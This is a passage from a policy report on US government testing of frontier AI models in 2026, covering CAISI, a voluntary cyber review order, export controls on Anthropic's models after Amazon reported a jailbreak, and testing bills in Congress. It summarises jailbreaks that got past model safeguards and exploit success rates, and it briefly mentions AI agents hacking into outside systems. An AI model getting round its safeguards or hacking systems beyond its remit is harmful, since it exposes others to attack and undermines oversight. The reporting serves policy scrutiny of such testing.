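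Some joint work still appeared during the pause. In late July, UK AISI listed an assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, that it had done with the American centre. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber skills. NIST also listed a joint evaluation by the two bodies among its news items. Perhaps officials made an exception for a foreign model, or for work with an ally that could publish anyway. The Associated Press nevertheless reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

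### A new name and a line to the White House

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows Trump's preferred vocabulary. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains that an executive order had directed the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST also retitled its general page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017), which still carries its original publication date.

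A change in who directs the staff may matter more. On October 12, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

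The same report suggests that the shift began much earlier. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months before, which would be around April, when Burns lost the directorship. Cairncross was therefore probably already helping to manage the centre in June, when he and other officials told it to stop publishing.

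The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. It is unclear whether the three officials ever moved. An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to examine, because there may be no published order setting out who can instruct the staff or overrule their findings.

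### Political influence and a small budget

Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could politicise decisions on issues like cybersecurity and biological weapons. They feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest.

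Others replied that being close to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although the United States has far more of the companies that build frontier models. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. With so little money and no legal powers, the centre depends heavily on whether people with authority listen to it. If the president's advisers hear directly from the testers, an alarming result is less likely to be overlooked in the Commerce Department.

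Both sides could be right, since a White House that pays more attention to the centre's findings also has more opportunity to interfere with them. So far there is more evidence for the critics' worry than for the benefits supporters hoped for. The White House reportedly removed a director because of where the director had previously worked, and officials who answer to the president stopped the public reports. The Associated Press found no increase in funding. None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result, and the move towards the White House was still recent in November.

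Burns's removal points to a risk that the centre will treat some companies better than others, whereas the critics mostly worry about favours to the industry as a whole. The administration was fighting with Anthropic while the centre was testing Anthropic's models. A company in that position might fear that officials would use the results against it, and under a voluntary agreement it could respond by handing over less. A rival on better terms with the White House might hope for gentler treatment. Publishing the centre's reports regularly would help with both problems, because outside researchers could compare how it treats different companies and repeat some of its tests. While the reports remain unpublished, researchers have to rely on what officials and developers choose to reveal.

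## The June 2026 executive order: a voluntary review of up to 30 days

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking skills before other outsiders get them. CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers, but Trump assigned the new review mainly to security agencies. The order doesn't give anyone the power to block a release. Even so, later that month, administration officials were approving which customers could use a new OpenAI model.

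### From the first reports to the signed order

Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts UK AISI's finding that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

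On May 4, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new AI models. A working group of technology executives and officials would look at ways to do this, according to a summary by the broadcaster CGTN (2026). The government would get "first access" to models with strong cyber capabilities. CAISI announced its three new agreements the next day. Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

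Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony, saying the order could weaken America's lead in AI. The draft provided for a 90-day review. The Next Web describes that review as mandatory, with formal authority for the government to evaluate frontier models, while Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk* describes it as voluntary. If the review was mandatory, Trump turned down the authority to compel one; otherwise, he mainly shortened a voluntary review. The government is withholding a draft dated three days after the cancelled ceremony, so the public record does not show which account is right.

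The order Trump signed 12 days later made participation voluntary, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press, and cut the review to at most 30 days.

### How the review works under section 3

The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The process has five steps:

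1. The departments develop a classified benchmark that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They set a threshold on that benchmark. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA director makes the determination, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.
4. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
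5. The developer and the government together select the partners that will get early access.

A developer can also ask officials whether a model it is still developing would count as covered. It may need to, because the threshold is classified too, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The wording leaves some doubt about step three. The sentence about the NSA director comes right after the one about setting the threshold, so the director may be deciding the threshold, the status of each model, or both. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) treats the director as having the final say, and points out that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

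NIST has only a small part in the process. The three departments must consult it, through the commerce secretary, when they design the benchmark and the framework, but it is not among those the NSA director must consult about the determination. The order does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI has experience testing models.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to its partners, though many news reports described it as a review before public release. A company that gave officials access on June 1 could send the model to banks and power companies on July 1 and open it to the public later. The order sets no length for this middle stage, which is meant to give defenders a head start. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and told Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks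 and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models the same month. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would have trouble using the clause against officials who started to treat the review as a licence.

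Section 3 does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming during the 30 days. They can ask the developer to wait or to strengthen its safeguards, but the section gives them no power to require either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that Trump provided no new money for the work and did not make clear what resources the benchmark would need.

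### Whether a president could compel the tests

Ball and Frazier published their legal analysis on May 5, while the White House was still deciding what to do. Ball is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. They doubted that a president could force developers into a review without Congress, and considered three statutes that a president might try to use.

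They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which mainly lets presidents restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency, and the Communications Act of 1934. They thought using either law to put American companies through a review would require a strained reading that courts would probably reject.

Ball and Frazier also considered the Defense Production Act, on which President Biden had based his reporting duty. Title I of the act lets a president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Title III covers loans, grants and other incentives to produce critical goods. Neither has much to do with examining a finished product. Title VII contains various administrative provisions, including a power to gather information from companies by taking testimony or inspecting their "books, records and properties". Ball and Frazier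 read this as a power to look for weak points in military supply chains. They concluded that forcing a company to hand over a model for testing does not fit that purpose, because a model made for the general market has little direct connection to any particular defence programme.

The Biden administration evidently read the act more broadly, and its practice is the best precedent for the other side, though a limited one. Ball and Frazier write that Biden used the act to require testing, but his order required companies to report their plans and the results of tests they had run. A demand for existing documents is easier to defend as information-gathering than a demand to run new tests on a model. Government lawyers could answer that a model is company property, that testing is the only useful way to inspect it, and that a model able to break into military networks plainly concerns national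 defence. Trump revoked Biden's order before any court had settled how far Title VII reaches.

Even if that answer succeeded, it would justify only compelled access, because a power to gather information does not obviously include a power to delay a product while officials study it. Ball and Frazier also left export-control law off their shortlist. The Commerce Department's use of that law in June suggests that a president who cannot order a test may still be able to make refusal very damaging for a company.

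Ball and Frazier proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release, so that the government could examine it. If CAISI concluded from publicly disclosed tests that the model would put critical infrastructure at risk, it would tell CISA. The head of CISA could then draw on an existing emergency fund to help states, towns and companies check their systems and strengthen their defences.

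They expected developers to agree out of self-interest. A company that skipped the test would face terrible publicity if its model then helped someone carry out a major attack, for example just before an election. Cooperation might also prevent a compulsory regime.

The plan has its own legal weakness, because the head of CISA can release the emergency money only after finding that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier argue that the mass release of a powerful hacking model would be significant enough, and they are probably right. But a general rise in attackers' abilities is harder to describe as a specific incident, or as imminent before anyone has used the model.

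Like their plan, Trump's order has a short voluntary window and gives defenders early help. But they wanted CAISI to do the testing with public methods, whereas the order uses a secret benchmark and has the NSA make the determination.

### Officials approve OpenAI's customers

OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would comply, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). On June 26, more than a month before the framework was due, the company announced that for now only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 20 customers had approval, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne.

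Under the order, developers and officials were supposed to select partners together. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI complied but said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

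OpenAI had judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, so the restriction went further than its safety policy required. It is hard to know how freely OpenAI agreed. Two weeks earlier the government had effectively taken a rival's models off the market, and a request from the same officials must have been difficult to refuse. In a lawyers' note on the order, Mondaq had warned that participation could become close to compulsory in practice, because companies that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. But OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about what Sol could do when combined with other tools.

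The restriction was short. GPT-5.6 was released to the public on July 9, 13 days after the announcement, according to the dates in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. On July 21, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

### The framework that companies can read and the public cannot

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been ready by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The officials did not plan to show it to anyone outside the process, according to sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*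 (2026).

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but leaves the last two criteria vague. During the review, officials keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which government employees can use it and log each use. Several officials take part in the review rather than a single office. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

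Officials learn more about what customers will get when they test a nearly finished model, but the developer then has little time to fix any problems they find. Thirty days may also be too few for a full sequence of tests like UK AISI's, which could take a month or more.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The order contains no such exemption. The exclusion is odd on security grounds, because a head start for defenders would be especially valuable with a model that nobody can recall. The smaller companies that build open models fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved" (Fortune, 2026). Few of these companies attended the August briefings. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the framework's secrecy favours large companies, because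 they know the review rules and their smaller competitors do not.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Before that criticism, on August 3, Axios had quoted a White House official as saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark does not explain why publication would do harm. The order makes the benchmark secret with good reason, since a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that reason hardly applies to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and who may log in. Foreign governments also did not know whether they could count as trusted partners. This mattered to Britain, whose institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos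 5.1 before its launch in September.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argues that officials are choosing, without "legal authority of any kind", which products companies can release. A truly voluntary programme would need very little authority, so the strength of this argument depends on how free companies are to decline the review.

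The suit has produced almost no text. The government redacted nearly all of the first 132 pages it released, as Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides agreed in September to narrow the request, but the administration still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the White House's cyber office told Protect Democracy that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. The office cited national security, confidential business information and legal privilege, among other grounds.

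The office did have to supply an index of what it was withholding, and the index is the best public evidence of how officials have used the review. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31, which supports the White House's statement that it met the deadline.
- The draft order of May 24 includes, by the government's description, "discussion of authorities between" the cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government treats this draft as its record of the legal basis for the framework.
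- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, sent between June 25 and September 17, that name partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The first of these messages went out a day before OpenAI's announcement, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they had a finished framework. The last came almost seven weeks after it, which means the practice continued over the summer. The government said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber office. This suggests that developers propose customers and officials then clear them, much as Altman had described. The index does not show how often officials refused a name, or whether any developer went ahead without clearance.

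*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on December 4, describes in passing a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". The messages partly support that description, at least for early access. There is less evidence that a developer needs permission for the later public release, and the order rules out using section 3 to require such permission.

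### Who checks the NSA, and who stays out

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and judges models by it. Because the benchmark is classified, outside experts cannot catch mistakes. A mistake could let a dangerous model reach customers without review or delay the launch of a harmless one by weeks.

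The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint independent assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, nonprofit laboratories that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They have staff and secure buildings suited to classified work, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before the government uses them. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which a hospital or bank that was left out could use to judge whether officials had treated it fairly.

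An extra assessor would take time out of a review that lasts 30 days at most. The federation replies that the burden is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Pentagon, but this addresses money and staffing better than the time limit. The centres are also independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find a technical error in the benchmark, but less able to resist pressure from their sponsor.

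The administration has since taken a different approach to outside checks. In October, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, began a 120-day effort to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). By early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The developers would presumably also pay these auditors, creating the conflict of interest that the federation's plan would avoid.

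Independent assessors cannot test a model that the government never receives. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The exclusion of open models, reported a month later, was a gap in the definition. The definition also had a smaller gap from the start, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was not especially good at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

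Ball and Frazier argued, in response to the first gap, that no large developer would want to be known for avoiding the test. That pressure works only if people can find out who took part, and the government has kept the list of participants secret. Companies also have reasons to hesitate. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, and points out that a government store of such details would attract hackers. The framework's reported access limits and logs partly address that concern, but a developer still has to trust officials with its most valuable product.

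## The export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory preclearance of AI models. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export-control law to take two Anthropic models off the market through a private letter to the company. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised the government more access to future models.

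### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. In most of Anthropic's products, flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

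The safeguards had to restrict a model with a strong ability to exploit software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a stripped-down version of the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release date several times and nobody objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to say that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

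Officials spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The letter threatened criminal charges if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

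The limit applied to people abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick apparently wanted this result. According to a reporter's post collected by Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

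### How access returned

Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. On June 26, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted partners, including the partners' foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

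The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company did in return. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon had reported in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. It also made four commitments:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
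- It will quickly tell officials about significant ways round its safeguards and let them test the fixes.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and supply computing power for official tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

S&P Global (2026) wrote in mid-July that the department had "partially reversed" the restriction, whereas Anthropic said the controls had been lifted. The accounts probably differ because Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations approved on June 26 and was still "coordinating" with the government about its other partners, including foreign ones. Officials therefore seem to have kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

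### What Amazon's researchers found

The government based its case on the jailbreak that Amazon had reported. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House officials also called the order a last resort. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the same jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

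Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

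On June 30, the company also conceded that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But by then the company had repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts took a similar view. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Dozens of other security practitioners called the controls misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. On the public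 evidence, Amazon had found a real gap in the safeguards, but attackers could get the same information elsewhere.

### Which public bodies had tested the models

The UK AI Security Institute had tested both the model's hacking skills and Fable's safeguards before the release, and its findings are in Anthropic's system card. Without safeguards, an early version of the model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The institute took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got past Fable's final safeguards and produced answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack, but not reliably for a long one.

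The British testers had not finished testing when Fable went on sale. Anthropic published their interim findings that day, so American officials could have read about a partial way around the safeguards two days before Amazon called. Read literally, the order three days later also barred the British testers from the model they were examining.

The role of the American centre, CAISI, before the release is less clear. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that "the US government" had helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but named no agency. The system card's section on cyber risks does not mention CAISI. On June 30 the company said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It did not say whether the researchers had tested the old ones before the launch or during the dispute. CAISI,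 whose public reports were on hold, published nothing on the question.

Asked about the evidence at a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global reported. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that CAISI's researchers thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which would make their work an odd basis for shutting the model down. The researchers may have assessed what the model could do without safeguards, or Anthropic's summary of their view may have been too favorable. Outsiders can't check without a published result.

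### The legal basis

The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never used one to control access to an AI model.

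Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 744.22(b) is a poor fit for Lutnick's letter, which restricted every foreign national, because it covers a short list of countries.

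It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. This rule, called "deemed export", is how an export order could apply to foreign engineers in San Francisco. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers.

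The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

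Government lawyers could respond that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable version of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that instructions for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular outputs.

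On June 15, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". Bloomberg published the letter the next day. The Harvard essay, which discusses the letter's text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether the order was lawful.

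### An emergency power with no procedure

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, gives the best short defence of the order, arguing that officials who think a jailbreak could hand foreigners a dangerous capability should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. An attacker can use a jailbreak within hours, while writing a regulation takes months. A mistake was also fairly easy to undo, because Anthropic could switch Fable back on. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that if Fable's safeguards were easy to break, the risk would be large enough to justify intervention with other technologies.

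Officials also felt that Anthropic had ignored the spirit of Trump's new order. They had told the company that Fable would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reported their complaint that Anthropic had gone ahead before the government set up the order's clearinghouse. But the order made participation voluntary, and the review framework was not due until August.

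A need to act quickly would not explain why the department explained so little afterwards. It published no standard for deciding which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify an order, no test result, no deadline for reviewing the order and no route of appeal. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Some were as basic as who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. Kessler later confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said that none had to.

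People who disagree about regulating AI criticised the same letter. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, called it the mandatory preclearance that Trump's order had said it was not creating. The letter was closer to a recall, since Fable was already on sale. But an administration official told Axios that future models at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which does sound like prior approval. Anthropic, by contrast, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write the standards.

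A published standard would also have helped the government answer the charge of favouritism. Officials said they had singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market matched Mythos. That is a reasonable cause for concern about a broad jailbreak, but nobody had found one, and weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. Anthropic was also still fighting the Pentagon in court for designating it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

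Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. This is a particular problem for CAISI, because the commerce secretary, who oversees it, could now shut down a company's product over a weakness the company reveals.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes a procedure for future cases. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on other companies' models. They would then judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, whether it works for long tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. The government's response could range from asking for a fix to cutting off public access. Under this procedure, the comparison with other companies' models would have come before Fable's shutdown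 rather than after it.

Anthropic is drafting a similar severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would give companies and officials a common vocabulary, but a public body would still need to do its own scoring, because the companies would be writing the scale for faults in their own products.

The export order has made it riskier for companies to decline the voluntary review. At the July hearing, a Democratic member asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in Trump's order.

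## Proposals in the United States to make testing compulsory

Congress has never required AI developers to submit their models for government testing, which is partly why officials resorted to export controls in June 2026. Members of both parties have proposed such a requirement since September 2025, but none had become law by early December 2026. Most of the proposals would require access to a model or an outside audit, but it is much less clear whether they would let anyone stop a release if the results were alarming.

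| Proposal | Who would test | What triggers the duty | Time before release | What the public body may decide | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025) | Energy Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations | No fixed period | Whether the developer has taken part; there is no pass mark | At least $1 million a day |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026) | Private auditors with a licence from CAISI | Developing frontier models | None | Which auditors get a licence | $1 million per violation |
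| Secure AI Development Act (Warner, July 2026) | NSA | A model's skill at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health | At least 21 days | What guidance to offer, which the developer may ignore | At least $100,000 a day |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, September 2026) | New AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | A frontier developer's release of a new model | At least 45 days | Binding technical standards and security controls | Not reported |

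### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with classified work, 90 days to set up a testing programme. Anyone deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's reporting order, would then have to take part.

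The duty would apply to a company once it took steps to begin training such a model. Officials could then request the code, training data and weights. The bill defines deployment as giving anyone outside the company access to a model, including by publishing its weights. It would therefore also require testing of open-weight models, which the White House's voluntary framework leaves out.

The department would attack each model at least as hard as it expects real attackers to, and give the developer a report on the risks. A developer meets its duty by taking part and handing over what officials request, even if the report finds serious risks. But the bill does not define taking part, and it sets no deadline for the tests. Officials could argue that a developer has not finished taking part until they have finished testing. Few companies would want to contest this in court while facing a fine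 of at least $1 million a day, so the duty to cooperate could work much like a requirement for prior approval.

Besides loss of control and use as a weapon, the department's list of dangers in the bill includes the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Officials would learn little about this erosion by testing a model in a laboratory, because it depends on how millions of people use the product.

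The two senators describe the programme mainly as a way to gather evidence. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The secretary could propose a new criterion to replace the computing threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed another law. This would prevent officials from expanding their own authority, but the threshold could become outdated.

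The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Almost a year later, its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In a letter, they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into outside systems and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed two quite different plans ten weeks apart. He introduced the first, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, on July 21 with no co-sponsors, according to AIP's science policy tracker entry *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require a developer to give the NSA its model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market.

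Warner chose a trigger based on what a model can do, or could do after modification. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would decide how to measure those capabilities. Five agencies or their heads would choose some of the members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Those experts would have to abstain from any vote that would directly benefit their employer.

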